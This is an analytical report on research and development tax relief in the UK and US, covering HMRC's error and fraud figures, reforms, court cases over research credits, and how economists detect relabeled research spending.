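HMRC's figure for error and fraud includes relabeled spending, but also arithmetic mistakes, invented expenses, real research that fails another condition of the scheme, and any valid claims that companies abandoned. HMRC publishes no separate figure for relabeling, but its breakdown of claims by size allows a rough estimate for 2021 to 2022.

Companies with £100,000 to £250,000 of reported spending claimed £600 million of relief, and 33 percent of their claims contained no qualifying research. If these claims were as large on average as the others in the bracket, they were worth about £200 million. Across all brackets, the same calculation gives about £820 million, or 16 percent of the relief small companies claimed and around 60 percent of the incorrect relief.

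Some of those companies may have invented their expenses. Claims with fraud indicators made up £255 million, or around 5 percent of the total value. Even if all of that was invented spending in claims with no research, £565 million would remain, or 11 percent of the relief. At the other extreme, if every overclaim by a company with some real research was also relabeling, the share would be the full 26 percent that HMRC found to be incorrect. Relabeled spending was therefore probably between a tenth and a quarter of the relief claimed, or less if many companies gave up valid claims.

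The published data cannot narrow this range because they do not show whether an overclaim came from relabeled salaries or a wrong calculation, or whether a company believed its agent. The upper end is close to the estimate for China, but that estimate covers only firms that moved up to a threshold, while HMRC's figure covers every small company that claimed.

### From 17.6 to 5.3 percent

HMRC has repeated the random enquiries and replaced its projections as results came in. The table shows error and fraud across both schemes combined, as a share of the relief's cost.

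| Year | Earlier estimate or projection | Latest figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2021 | 3.6% | 16.7% (£1.13 billion) | Measured |
| 2021 to 2022 | – | 17.6% (£1.34 billion) | Measured |
| 2022 to 2023 | 13.3% | 9.9% (£759 million) | Measured |
| 2023 to 2024 | 7.8%, then 6.5% | 6.4% (£493 million) | Measured |
| 2024 to 2025 | 5.9% | 5.3% (£442 million) | Projected |
| 2025 to 2026 | – | 5.3% (£475 million) | Projected |

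The 9.9 percent comes from Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025), and the last three figures come from HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). Older news reports often mix measurements with projections. The BBC's *Error and fraud in business tax schemes cost £4.1bn* gives a loss of £4.1 billion since 2020, which matches the sum of two measured years and two projected ones. Replacing the projections with later measurements brings the total for those four years to £3.7 billion.

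Error and fraud clearly fell after 2021 to 2022. In the small-company scheme, the rate dropped from 25.8 percent that year to 11.1 percent in 2023 to 2024. The fall from 9.9 to 6.4 percent in the final year is harder to interpret. HMRC reports that the small-company rate in 2023 to 2024 was not statistically different from the year before, and gives a range of 7.4 to 15.5 percent for it.

Part of the drop in the combined error rate from 9.9 to 6.4 percent also came from a shift of relief towards RDEC, where the error rate is only 3.2 percent. According to SME Web's *R&D tax relief claims falling by a third spark fears*, relief in the small-company scheme fell by 29 percent that year to £3.15 billion, while relief under RDEC rose by 36 percent to £4.41 billion. Much of this shift happened because the government had changed the tax rates to make the small-company scheme less generous and RDEC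 more generous. If the two schemes had kept their shares from the year before, the combined error rate would have been about 7.8 percent, so the shift accounts for around two-fifths of the drop.

Changes in HMRC's method make the series harder to compare across years. The random enquiries cover small companies. Until the latest accounts, HMRC relied on assumptions to estimate errors by large businesses, but experienced caseworkers have now reviewed random samples of large companies' claims. HMRC also revises the cost of the relief as late claims arrive. Its accounts for 2023 to 2024 put the cost at £9.4 billion, including a £1.7 billion correction for 2018 to 2019. The £493 million is 6.4 percent of the remaining £7.7 billion. HMRC has since lowered its estimate of the year's cost to £6.9 billion, so the £493 million is less certain than the percentage.

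The projections of 5.3 percent assume very little further improvement among small companies, whose rate stays at 11 percent in both years. These companies account for about 86 percent of the projected error and fraud. HMRC describes the figures as illustrative and warns that they cannot be compared directly with earlier years because the schemes have merged. The NAO, which audits government departments for Parliament, qualified its opinion on HMRC's 2025 to 2026 accounts because of error and fraud in research reliefs and child benefit.

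### The crackdown

The government changed how companies claim, how much they get and who receives the payment. From April 2021, it capped small companies' claims based on their payroll taxes, which makes it harder for a company with hardly any staff to claim a large sum. In July 2022, HMRC set up a unit to deal with abuse of the relief.

Since August 2023, every claim has needed an additional information form that describes the research and names a company officer responsible for the claim and any adviser who worked on it. For accounting periods from April 2023, companies that are claiming for the first time, or have not claimed in the previous three years, must also notify HMRC in advance. An agent can no longer search a restaurant's old accounts for research and submit a claim without warning. The form raises the cost of disguise in the earlier formula and gives officers a description of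 the research to compare with the company's actual business.

The government also restricted how agents collect their fees. In November 2023 it stopped companies from assigning new rights to their relief, and from April 2024 it barred most payments of relief into agents' accounts. Agents can still legally charge commission, but a company now receives its relief directly and can see how large the fee is before paying it.

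By October 2024, HMRC had over 500 people working on research compliance. It opened 9,700 checks in 2023 to 2024, up from 8,300 the year before, and the tax it recovered rose from £288 million to £441 million. But the share of claims it checked rose to 17 percent mainly because there were fewer claims. If companies had filed 90,000 claims again, 9,700 checks would have covered about 11 percent. Since May 2026, small companies have been able to ask HMRC to rule on up to two difficult points before they claim, according to Bloomberg Tax's *HMRC Launches Advance Assurance Service for R&D Tax Claims* (2026).

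At the same time, relabeling became less profitable. In April 2023 the government cut the extra deduction from 130 to 86 percent and the cash rate from 14.5 to 10 percent, so a loss-making company got £18.60 for each £100 of research instead of £33.35. The national figures don't show how much of the fall in errors came from the smaller reward rather than the forms and checks.

### Who stopped claiming

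Small companies made 71,905 claims for 2021 to 2022 and 55,325 for the following year. Strutt (2025), in *An examination of 2025’s R&D Tax Credit Statistics*, gives 36,885 for 2023 to 2024, about half the number two years earlier. Total relief fell only 2 percent, to £7.6 billion, according to HMRC's *Research and Development Tax Credits Statistics* (2025).

The Association of Taxation Technicians thinks some of the firms that stopped claiming were genuine claimants. Tax Adviser's *R&D changes risk discouraging genuine innovation* (2025) reports that first-time claims in the small-company scheme fell by 45 percent in 2022 to 2023, to 7,230, before the major reforms took effect. Overall claims fell by 21 percent that year, and TaxWatch's *New statistics show HMRC’s clampdown on R&D claims beginning to take effect* (2024) said it was unclear whether this was good or bad news.

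HMRC points out that the largest reduction in value was in claims for less than £20,000 of spending and, by sector, in arts, entertainment and hospitality, where it would not expect much research. The 45 percent fall among first-time claimants fits this explanation too. In the random sample for 2021 to 2022, 46 percent of first-time claims contained no qualifying research, so the fall is roughly what one would see if only those claims had vanished. But some small companies with real projects may also have stopped claiming, because they have the least to gain from completing a long form and risking a dispute.

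False claims alone can't explain the later fall. In the random sample, 30 percent of claims contained no qualifying research. At that rate, about 21,600 of the 71,905 claims for 2021 to 2022 had none. By 2023 to 2024 the number of claims had fallen by 35,000, so even if every claim without research had disappeared, over 13,000 with at least some research disappeared too. The latest count is provisional, and late claims may reduce this figure somewhat. Many of those companies had overclaimed, and others may have closed or decided that the lower rates weren't worth the trouble. But the crackdown and the rate cuts seem to have deterred a good deal of legitimate claiming, though not necessarily the research itself.

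Companies that did claim could face a long wait. In 2023 to 2024 HMRC processed 92 percent of claims within its goal of 40 days, but it counts a claim as processed once it has opened a check, and the average check took 246 days. Nearly a quarter of checks ended without any correction. Complaints doubled to 423, but this was less than 5 percent of checks. HMRC upheld 207 of the 475 complaints it decided that year. It has acknowledged that its service sometimes fell short and has started work on clearer letters, more consistent penalties and better routes for technical questions. HMRC staff independent of the original decision-makers concluded 251 formal reviews and left the decision unchanged in 214 of them.

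### New thresholds

For accounting periods from April 2024, the government moved most companies, whatever their size, to a merged credit of 20 percent. The credit is taxable, so a loss-making company receives about £16.20 for each £100 it spends on research, less than half of what the old scheme paid.

Loss-making small companies that spend heavily on research can claim a larger relief, which combines an 86 percent extra deduction with a cash rate of 14.5 percent and pays £26.97 for each £100 of research spending. To qualify, a company must devote at least 30 percent of its spending to research, which creates a notch like the ones in China. A company with costs of £1 million and £290,000 of reported research receives about £47,000 from the merged credit. If it relabels £10,000 of other spending as research, it reaches the threshold and receives about £81,000, although it gives up its tax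 loss.

The first statistics on the merged scheme came out in September 2026. According to the news site London Loves Business, companies claimed £8.2 billion for 2024 to 2025, up from £7.8 billion, and the average claim rose by 27 percent. These figures imply that the number of claims fell again, by about 17 percent. Large companies' research spending rose by 14 percent while other companies' spending was roughly flat, so the companies that stopped claiming probably spent little on research. The figures are provisional and do not measure how many of the remaining claims are correct.

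The Budget of 28 October 2026 gave companies another reason to report research. *UK Autumn Budget 2026* (Amdor, Brown and colleagues, 2026) lists no change to the research reliefs among the headline measures, but the Budget introduced a lower capital gains tax rate for founders who sell shares in their company from April 2027. The rate is 10 percent instead of 24, on up to £10 million of gains. To qualify, the company must pass two of three tests (BCLP, *Autumn Budget 2026*, 2026). Two concern growth in sales and staff, and the third requires at least £1.5 million of qualifying research spending, on which the company has claimed relief, in the three years before the sale.

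Suppose a company has passed one of the growth tests and has £1.45 million of qualifying spending. Another £50,000 of such spending could save its founder up to about £1.4 million in tax, far more than the company would get from the research relief. HMRC generally has only 12 months to open a check into a research claim, so by the time of the sale it may have to challenge the older spending through the founder's tax return.

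## The United States research credit in audits and courts

American court opinions show some of what happened inside companies that claimed the research credit. That detail is missing from HMRC's random audits, which measure how many British claims were wrong. A firm that disputes a decision by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, has to prove in court what its employees did and what the work cost. In two recent cases, firms lost credits mainly because their records did not separate research from ordinary production. In another, an architecture firm lost most of its claim because its clients were paying for the work.

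### Four tests and a list of exclusions

Section 41 of the US tax code sets the credit at 20 percent of qualifying spending above a base amount. A firm can instead choose a simplified version, which pays 14 percent of qualifying spending above half the firm's average for the previous three years. For a firm whose qualifying spending is steady, that comes to 7 percent of the total. Wages, supplies, rented computers and usually 65 percent of payments to outside researchers can qualify.

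The IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025), which explain the form for claiming the credit, describe a four-part test. In plainer terms, it requires that:

- the firm spends the money on research "in the experimental or laboratory sense", to settle whether or how it can develop something, or which design is right;
- the work relies on engineering, computer science, or the physical or biological sciences;
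- the firm intends to use the results in a new or improved product, process, technique, formula, invention or piece of software;
- substantially all of the research activities belong to a process of experimentation, in which the firm identifies an uncertainty and evaluates one or more ways to resolve it.

A firm has to apply the whole test separately to each product or process, which the law calls a business component. "Substantially all" means at least 80 percent, measured by cost or on another reasonable basis. According to Mondaq's *R&D Credits*, once a component reaches 80 percent, the rest of the research on it qualifies too.

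This makes the 80 percent threshold a notch, where relabeling a little spending can make much more of it qualify. Suppose the pump maker spends $1 million on research wages for a new pump, but only $790,000 of that is for experimentation, so the pump fails the test. If the firm relabels another $10,000 of the wages as experimentation, the full $1 million qualifies. A "shrinking-back" rule softens the threshold by letting a firm that fails on the whole pump apply the test to the seal alone, and then to still smaller parts, though the firm needs to know what it spent on the seal.

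The law also excludes several kinds of work that would otherwise qualify. The pump maker gets no credit for adapting an existing pump to one customer's pipes, for duplicating a rival's pump, or for research that a customer funds. The credit also does not cover surveys, social science, research outside the United States, or research after commercial production begins. Software for a firm's own administration has to pass a stricter test.

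### Percentages from interviews

After the work is over, many firms commission a study to find what share of each salary qualifies. According to Hehle (2026), in *Section G Retires the Year-End R&D Credit Study*, most firms rely on spreadsheets and interviews. R&D World's *IRS R&D tax credit changes coming* adds that claims used to rest on timesheets, job titles and lists of activities, and that firms often waited for an audit notice before linking the costs to particular products.

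A typical calculation starts with job titles that sound technical. Someone then estimates the share of each person's time that went into research, and a consultant multiplies that share by the person's wages. If a manager estimates an engineer's share at 60 percent when it was 40, $30,000 of a $150,000 salary is relabeled as research. The manager may not remember the true share, and a higher guess brings a larger credit.

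A firm can easily relabel ordinary work as research in an interview, so courts ask for stronger evidence. The firm has to prove that it is entitled to the credit, and the regulations require records, in any format, with enough detail to support the expenses. If the records are incomplete, a judge may estimate the amount under the *Cohan* rule, named after a 1930 case, but only after the firm has shown that qualified research took place. R&D World says that firms must document research as they do it. The regulations do not require this, but records made at the time are far more persuasive in court than a later study.

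### A shipyard that claimed whole vessels

*Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner* (Judge Brennan, 2023), decided by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, concerned an Indiana shipyard whose parent company had claimed the credit for 11 vessels. Each was the first of its kind the yard had built. The two sides agreed that a tanker barge and a dry dock would represent the others. For these two, the company claimed about $2.7 million in production wages and $5.8 million in supplies. It also claimed $609,276 in estimated wages for engineers, managers and draftsmen across all 11 vessels.

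So most of the claim was for building ships that customers had ordered. The company argued that the vessels were new, and one of its technicians estimated that 87 percent of the production time on the tanker had gone into items that differed from those on an earlier tanker. A federal court in Texas had once accepted newness as evidence in the case of another shipbuilder, Trinity Industries. The Seventh Circuit rejected that approach because the 80 percent rule applies to activities. Welding from a finished drawing is the same activity whether or not the part is new.

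Of the office wages, the company attributed $173,996 to its lead engineer, and a colleague testified that 60 percent was a reasonable share of his time to count as research. But the engineer also managed payrolls, handled personnel issues, dealt with clients and put together bids. The draftsmen turned other people's calculations into drawings. Some of the staff had probably done research, but the company had not recorded how much, or divided the $609,276 among the vessels, so the court couldn't calculate the 80 percent fraction for any vessel.

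The Tax Court, which heard the case first, had tried the generous assumption that all $609,276 went to experimentation on the tanker and none of the production wages did. That put the share for experimentation at 19.6 percent.

The company did win a legal point that helps other firms. The Tax Court had ruled that wages for building a prototype could never count as experimentation, but the Seventh Circuit held that they can if the firm uses the prototype to test alternatives scientifically. The shipyard hadn't shown that it did this. It measured how much water the finished tanker displaced, and it partly submerged and raised the dry dock, but the judges considered these tests closer to quality control. The company received no credit and still had to pay a penalty.

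Even so, the judges thought the yard had surely done some research. A side plate on the dry dock went through five design revisions, and the company might have won a credit for that part if it had kept separate records. All of the roughly $9 million was disallowed, but nobody can tell how much of it was ordinary spending relabeled as research.

### Chicken feed as research

In *Gary C. George and Robin A. George v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (Judge Greaves, 2026), the records were better and the Tax Court's decision was mixed. The Georges' company, one of the largest American poultry producers, processed about 3.5 million birds a week. A nutritionist revised the feed recipes weekly, and employees recorded the weight, deaths and costs of each flock. Anyone who searches such data later can find a feed change followed by a measurement and call it a trial, which the IRS argued the company's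 consultant had done.

The company had not claimed the credit on its original returns. After its accountant referred it to a consultant, it filed amended returns for 2012 to 2014 claiming more than $4.4 million in credits, according to Taft's *R&D Tax Credits*, a law firm's analysis. The outcomes in the table come from Current Federal Tax Developments' *Which Came First*, a summary prepared with help from the AI tool NotebookLM.

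| Claimed trial | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Higher doses of the feed additive salinomycin | Feed recipes from the time list the standard dose | Disallowed |
| Different doses of the feed additive phytase | Recipes list a constant 0.4 pounds per ton | Disallowed |
| The probiotic Floramax | No reliable record of which flocks received it | Disallowed |
| The probiotics Sporulin and Calsporin | The company tested a product, analyzed the data and tried another when it failed | Allowed |
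| The vaccine HatchPak with the drug Tylan | The 2012 trial resolved the uncertainty | Allowed for 2012 only |
| Ways of giving a vaccine called LT | Witnesses could not say in which year the trials took place | Disallowed |
| Giving another vaccine first, to reduce side effects | Experience with breeding hens had not settled the question for meat chickens | Allowed |
| A new genetic line, Ross 708 | The company compared it with a control group | Allowed |

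The feed recipes were good evidence because the company wrote them to feed chickens and had no reason to adjust them for a tax claim. A consultant can write a convincing account of a trial two years later, but can't easily change the recipes the feed mill used.

The court accepted the consultant's study where other evidence supported it. It also rejected the argument that a company that constantly collects data can only be doing routine monitoring.

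KPMG (2026) reports that, for the trials that passed, the company could count the full cost of raising the birds because the court treated the birds as prototypes. But the company would have had to feed its chickens anyway. A rule that counts only the extra cost of the experiment, like the OECD's for new nuclear power stations, would have covered the additive and perhaps some staff time. Under the court's reading, a company that runs a small experiment can lawfully count a large feed bill as qualifying expenditure.

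The IRS is in a similar dispute with J.G. Boswell, a group that grows cotton and tomatoes. Roberson, Donatello and colleagues (2026), in *Research Credit Audits*, explain that the IRS sees much of the claimed research as work on the production process and wants only the costs above those of normal production to qualify. The growers want to count all the costs of their trials. The National Association of Manufacturers and the American Chemistry Council support them, arguing that the statute makes no exception for ordinary production costs. The trial took place in November 2025, and the Tax Court had not ruled when the article came out in June 2026.

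The Georges also lacked records of research spending in the earlier years used for the base. The court rejected their estimate and applied a flat rate of 6 percent, which the law provides for firms with no research in some of those years. Missing records may not cost a company with steady spending much, because it would get only 7 percent under the normal calculation. Tax advisers have nonetheless treated this part of the ruling as a serious defeat.

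The court also declined to impose the penalties still in dispute, because it found that the couple had relied on their consultant in good faith. They had already conceded penalties for two other years. In an earlier case, the court had refused to excuse another client of the same consultant. The consultant's report for the couple ran to nearly 100 pages. A thorough report can therefore help protect a firm from penalties, so that if its claim fails, it may lose only the credit, the interest and its legal costs.

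### Who paid for the architects' research

*Smith v. Commissioner* concerned who had funded an architecture firm's research. The Tax Court examined six sample projects, according to KPMG's *U.S. Tax Court* (2026). To claim the credit, a firm must keep substantial rights to the results. If its payment also depends on the research succeeding, the research counts as funded by the firm.

On two projects, the contracts gave the client the copyright and made all project data the client's property. The architects needed written approval to reuse any of it, so they got no research credit. On the other four, the architects kept enough rights, but the clients paid as the work progressed or as each phase ended. The court held that these payment terms did not put the firm at risk if a new design failed. To make payment depend on success, a contract would have to define success with specific, measurable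 criteria.

The firm can still claim a credit on the four projects for any research costs above what the client paid. If it spent $100,000 on qualifying research for a project and received $80,000, it could count the remaining $20,000 toward the credit. But an architect's fee normally covers the entire project, including work that isn't research, so the firm will rarely have anything to claim on a profitable project.

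An auditor can check this exclusion more easily than the test for experimentation, because whether it applies depends mostly on the contract. The exclusion also covers genuine research. The architects may have solved difficult technical problems on all six projects and still be entitled to no credit, so their loss is little evidence of relabeling.

### What the IRS now asks for

The IRS has tried to get better evidence before a dispute reaches court. A firm that adds or increases a credit on an amended return, as the Georges did, must list every business component in the calculation when it files the claim, according to the accounting firm Aprio. During a transition period that runs until January 10, 2027, the IRS sends the firm a letter if anything is missing and gives it 45 days to correct the claim, according to the accounting firm RSM.

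For tax years that begin in 2026 or later, most firms also have to complete Section G of Form 6765 with their original return. They list their business components from largest to smallest until they cover 80 percent of qualifying expenditure, up to a maximum of 50 components. For each component, the firm reports separate wage totals for people who did the research, directly supervised it or directly supported it, along with the cost of supplies, rented computers and outside research. Elsewhere on the form, it reports how much of the total went to company officers and whether it included new categories of expense.

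A firm that starts claiming a new category of spending as research must also add that category to its base years, which weakens the incentive to relabel. Suppose a firm using the simplified credit has $100,000 of routine testing costs every year and starts to call them research. It gains $14,000 if it changes only the current year, but $7,000 if it also adds the same costs to the three earlier years.

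Section G would have exposed the gap in the shipyard's claim, because the company would have had to divide the office wages among the vessels to complete it, though it could have guessed at the division. A firm filing an original return enters names and amounts on the form, but not the uncertainty it was trying to resolve. The British form does require a description of the research.

Many smaller claimants can skip Section G on an original return. The exemption covers firms with no more than $1.5 million of qualifying spending and average revenue of up to $50 million, as well as certain young companies with revenue under $5 million that use the credit against payroll taxes. In the UK's random audits for 2021 to 2022, claims for less than £1 million of spending accounted for about four-fifths of the incorrect relief in the small-company scheme. If American errors follow a similar pattern,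 the exemption covers many of the claims that most need checking.

The accounting firm Plante Moran (2024) reported that many comments from businesses raised concerns about the new section, although IRS examiners already asked for much of the same information during audits. The IRS made the section optional for another year and extended the comment period on the instructions to March 2026.

The most specific complaint concerns sampling. A company with thousands of projects may examine a random sample and extrapolate to the rest, but Section G requires figures for the company's largest components even if they weren't in the sample. The American Bar Association's tax section asked for clear guidance allowing samples. In March 2026, an IRS adviser agreed that firms shouldn't have to look outside their sample and said changes would come. The complaint is reasonable, because a well-drawn, carefully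 checked sample is better evidence than hurried estimates for 50 products.

### Fewer people to check

The forms help only if someone can judge the answers. Roberson and colleagues, who advise companies at KPMG, report that the IRS lost about 27 percent of its workforce in 2025, including 26 percent of the revenue agents who conduct audits. They also cite a ProPublica report that the agency eliminated 120 of the roughly 260 engineering jobs in its large-business division. An accountant can confirm that the pump maker paid an engineer, but may need an engineer's help to tell whether a new seal posed a real technical problem.

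The same advisers have not noticed a meaningful fall in the number of audits, but they do see more junior engineers on them, who often know little about the industry they are examining. They expect the IRS to use AI to pick out suspicious returns, such as a credit that jumps without any change in revenue or staff, or a first claim from an old business that has not changed its products. Language models also make it easier for firms to produce technical-sounding accounts of routine work. Auditors have started to look for generic text repeated across projects, and for descriptions that do not match records made at the time of the work.

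Court cases can't be used to estimate an American error rate comparable to HMRC's, because the IRS chooses which returns to audit and firms decide which disputes to take to trial. The older GAO figures that Hall and van Reenen cited are less affected by this selection, because the IRS then audited most returns with a research credit. The average reduction was about 20 percent, not far from HMRC's estimate for small companies. But an auditor may disallow real research for lack of records, and the figures are more than 25 years old.

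### When firms gained by not calling work research

From 2022 to 2024, American tax law also gave some firms a reason to label research as ordinary spending. Section 174 had let firms deduct research costs immediately since 1954. A 2017 law ended this for tax years beginning after 2021, as Mondaq's *To Expense Or Amortize R&D, That Is The Question* explains. Firms then had to spread deductions for domestic research over five years and for foreign research over 15, while they could still deduct most ordinary wages immediately.

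A firm that earns $1 million and pays all of it to its engineers makes no profit. If the engineers did domestic research, the firm could deduct only $100,000 of their pay in the first year, because the deduction was spread over five years starting at the middle of the tax year. It would have a taxable profit of $900,000 and owe $189,000 at the 21 percent rate. If it described the same work as routine engineering, it would owe nothing.

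The firm could not avoid the delay in deductions and still claim the credit, because the credit covers only spending that counts as research under section 174. Whether the research label was worth using depended on the firm. Mondaq's guide to the credit puts its value at roughly $1 for every $10 of qualifying spending, or $100,000 here. The firm would still have $89,000 to pay in the first year, but it would take the remaining deductions in later years. At an interest rate of 8 percent, the delay would cost about $36,000, much less than the credit is worth.

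A firm with plenty of cash and a good claim to the credit therefore still gained by reporting research, but one that was short of cash, or whose research did not qualify, had reason to label its research as something else. This could include a firm whose research was funded by a customer, since section 41 excludes such research from the credit while section 174 may still apply to it.

This complicates any study of research spending in those years. If firms reported less research in 2022, they may have done less or only described it differently, and a rise in 2025 would be just as ambiguous. An economist comparing the two years to measure the effect of tax policy could mistake two changes of label for a fall and recovery in research.

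In July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act added section 174A, which restored the immediate deduction for domestic research. Some firms could also amend earlier returns, which Cohn (2026), in *R&D tax break window closes July 6*, described as a last chance to recover deductions from up to three previous years. Firms no longer have their main reason to hide domestic research, but the credit still gives them a reason to exaggerate it. For example, a firm that described its engineers' work as routine in 2023 may now want to classify the same work as research.

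Companies must still deduct the cost of research done abroad over 15 years, and that research earns no credit. A company that spends $1 million on it can deduct only about $33,000 in the first year, so it would gain by mislabeling the work as ordinary foreign engineering or as research done in the United States.

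## How economists detect relabeled research in data

In a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Guceri and Liu used British corporation tax records to study a reform of research incentives. They estimated that companies spent more than an extra pound on research for each pound of tax the government gave up. But the companies reported this spending themselves, so some of the increase may have been relabeled ordinary spending. To separate real research from relabeling, economists compare reported research with something harder to relabel, such as patents, payments to outsiders, or a second report the firm made for another purpose.

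### Patents and productivity

If the pump maker reports its installation engineer as a researcher, its reported research spending rises but it has nothing new to patent. *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2020) therefore examines patents as well as reported spending to test whether British tax relief produced real research.

In August 2008 the UK opened its small-company scheme to larger firms, in part by raising the ceiling on a firm's total assets from €43 million to €86 million. Firms in the scheme could deduct an extra 75 percent of their research spending, while firms outside it could deduct an extra 30 percent. A firm with assets of €85 million is probably much like one with €87 million, so if firms just below the ceiling do more research than firms just above it, the larger deduction is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression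 discontinuity design. One study sorted firms by their assets in 2007, before they had much reason to adjust them, and compared 5,888 firms with assets between €61 million and €111 million.

Before the reform, neither research nor patents jumped at €86 million. In 2009 to 2011, firms just below the ceiling reported about £60,000 more research a year than firms just above it, compared with a pre-reform average of £74,000. They also filed between 0.042 and 0.069 more patents a year, depending on the calculation, compared with an earlier average of 0.064. Most firms filed none. The extra patenting continued through 2015. A firm doesn't need a patent to claim the relief, so it had no reason to file one to support a weak claim. In the published version of the study, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023) report that patenting also rose after adjusting for quality, and that the large effects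 came from firms short of finance.

So the relief did produce real research, but patents rose less than spending, which leaves room for some relabeling. In the estimates that compare firms with their own past, spending rose by 82 percent of its earlier average and patents by 66 percent. If real research kept yielding patents at the old rate, about a fifth of the extra spending yielded none, which is a rough upper guess at relabeling in these estimates. Firms tend to start with their best projects, so patents would probably rise less than spending even if every claim were honest. The margins of error are also wide.

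Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also looked for a drop in other expenses at the ceiling, which is how relabeling showed up in China, and found none. But this check could miss relabeling, because a firm with €86 million of assets probably has administrative costs in the millions, and an average shift of £60,000 would be hard to see.

HMRC's random audits found that about a quarter of the small-company relief was incorrect in 2020 to 2021. This does not contradict the patent result, because the audits cover different years and mostly much smaller firms. British companies made 53,000 research claims in total from 2000 to 2011, and 89,300 in 2020 to 2021 alone. Agents selling claims to restaurants would have had little effect on patenting among firms near the €86 million ceiling.

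Patent counts also miss a lot of research. Only 189 firms in the sample filed any patents between 2009 and 2013, and a firm that keeps its discoveries secret would look like one that relabels. The count can rise even when research doesn't. A firm might use its tax savings to patent inventions it already had, although this would explain a jump in 2009 better than six more years of extra filings. Some countries tax income from patents at a lower rate. Hu, Song and Wilson (2026), in *The Innovation Trade-off of IP Box Regimes*, examine whether such rates lead firms to move resources from scientific publications to patents, and find no change in research spending. Where patents bring a tax benefit, a rise in patents is poor evidence that a firm is doing more research.

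Productivity is a broader measure of output but harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that research spending raises productivity less in mainland China than in Taiwan, and they attribute the seemingly low return to relabeling. Bad research would produce the same pattern, and they could separate the two explanations only because they also had the drop in administrative expenses.

### Pay, contracts and equipment

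A pump maker can relabel an engineer as a researcher by changing the job description. Outside contracts and equipment are harder to relabel, because an outside laboratory keeps its own copy of the contract and an inspector can look at a test rig. So if a new credit raises reported research wages but not spending on outside contracts or research equipment, relabeling is a more likely explanation.

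Ajay Agrawal, Carlos Rosell and Timothy Simcoe made such a comparison in their 2020 paper *Tax Credits and Small Firm R&D Spending*. In 2004 Canada let more small private firms claim a 35 percent credit instead of 20 percent, on a larger amount of research. The firms that became eligible increased their research spending by 17 percent on average. Spending on contracted research responded more strongly than research wages, and firms that had recently bought research equipment responded more strongly than others. The three economists attribute both patterns to the fixed costs of expanding research, which are lower for a firm that can contract it out or already has a laboratory.

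It is also the opposite of what we would expect if firms had mainly relabeled their own staff. But contractors can do routine work too, and may be willing to call it development on the invoice. Real contracts don't rule out relabeling, since the Chinese company that disguised purchased technology as commissioned research had them.

Tavakoli found instead that among the quarter of firms that did the most research relative to their size, the response to tax credits came mainly through research wages. These firms may have hired researchers or relabeled other employees as researchers. They may also have paid the same researchers more, which is neither new research nor relabeling.

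Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used wage data from a national household survey and found that federal research spending raised the pay of scientists and engineers, especially in defense-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. It takes years to train a physicist, so when the government suddenly pays for more physics, employers bid for the same people. Goolsbee studied direct government spending on research rather than tax credits, but the mechanism is similar. Postrel, in *Rerouting the pork barrel*, adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defense, got no such raises, which makes a general rise in engineers' pay a less likely explanation.

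Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50 percent too high because they overlook increases in researchers' pay. Suppose a subsidy leads a firm to raise its research payroll from $10 million to $12 million. If pay rises by 10 percent, the existing team costs $11 million, and only the remaining $1 million buys more research. An economist checking the payroll for relabeling would find no false entries. Higher pay also makes research more expensive for firms that get no subsidy, so some may do less.

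Counting researchers instead of dollars removes the effect of raises, but firms can also inflate a headcount. According to The Logic's *Shredding tax credits*, some business people interviewed for a Canadian government report in 2016 complained that companies could pad their research departments because the credit would cover much of the cost. The extra employees would actually work in the research department, so they would be included in a headcount and would probably pass most audits.

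### Two reports of the same research

A firm may report its research spending to a tax authority, a statistical office and its investors. Only the tax claim earns a credit, so economists can look for firms that claim more research spending than they report elsewhere.

The reports also differ for innocent reasons. When Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared British totals, the spending in tax claims was about 70 percent of the business research in the official survey. They expected a gap because the tax definition was narrower and left out capital spending. By the end of the 2010s the tax claims had overtaken the survey. Large-scale relabeling could produce that result, but so could a survey that missed research. In 2022 the Office for National Statistics, which runs the survey, concluded that the survey had missed many small firms that do research, and raised its estimates of business research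 by more than half. A year later, HMRC's first random audits showed that a good deal of the claimed research was not research. Nobody could have worked out the size of either error from the gap alone.

Comparisons are more informative firm by firm. Reberioux (2023), in *How Tax Credit Shapes Firm R&D Strategies?*, divides the tax relief each French firm received by its real research spending, which is measured from a separate source. If the law grants 30 percent and a firm received €45 for each €100 of research, the firm claimed for at least €50 of spending that the separate source did not count. The excess could be relabeled spending, or research that source missed. Bozio, Irac and Py (2014), in *Impact of research tax credit on R&D and innovation*, combined research surveys, tax records, company characteristics and patents to study France's 2008 reform. An economist can use these data to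 check whether firms whose claims grew faster than the research they reported in surveys also failed to patent more. Finding both would be much stronger evidence of relabeling than finding either alone.

Economists can also look for signs of relabeling in company accounts. Laplante, Skaife and colleagues (2019), in *Limits of tax regulation*, studied firms that use the vagueness of tax reporting to classify indirect costs as research and claim the American credit. They found that a firm one standard deviation higher on their measure of this practice reported an effective tax rate 1.7 percent lower, on average. Such firms also recorded larger liabilities for uncertain tax benefits, which American accounting rules require when a firm has taken a tax benefit that may not survive an audit. This suggests that managers or their auditors doubted some of the claims, although a firm can doubt a genuine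 claim, and the liabilities also cover other tax disputes.

Even honest firms can have tax and accounting figures that disagree. Brown and Krull (2008), in *Stock options, R&D, and the R&D tax credit*, point out that when research employees exercise stock options, the employer's research credit goes up without reducing its reported earnings. Firms that relabel may also report the same figures in both places. According to Shen (2013), investors value research above other operating expenses, so managers have a reason to relabel ordinary costs in the accounts as well. If the pump maker reports its installation engineer as a researcher to both the tax authority and its shareholders, economists cannot detect the relabeling by comparing the two reports.

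### Reading claims and invoices

Tax authorities increasingly hold the text of claims and can search it with software. In the UK, every claim since August 2023 has included a description of the research. HMRC could train a language model on the claims it has examined in random audits, where officers have already decided which contained research, and use it to score the rest.

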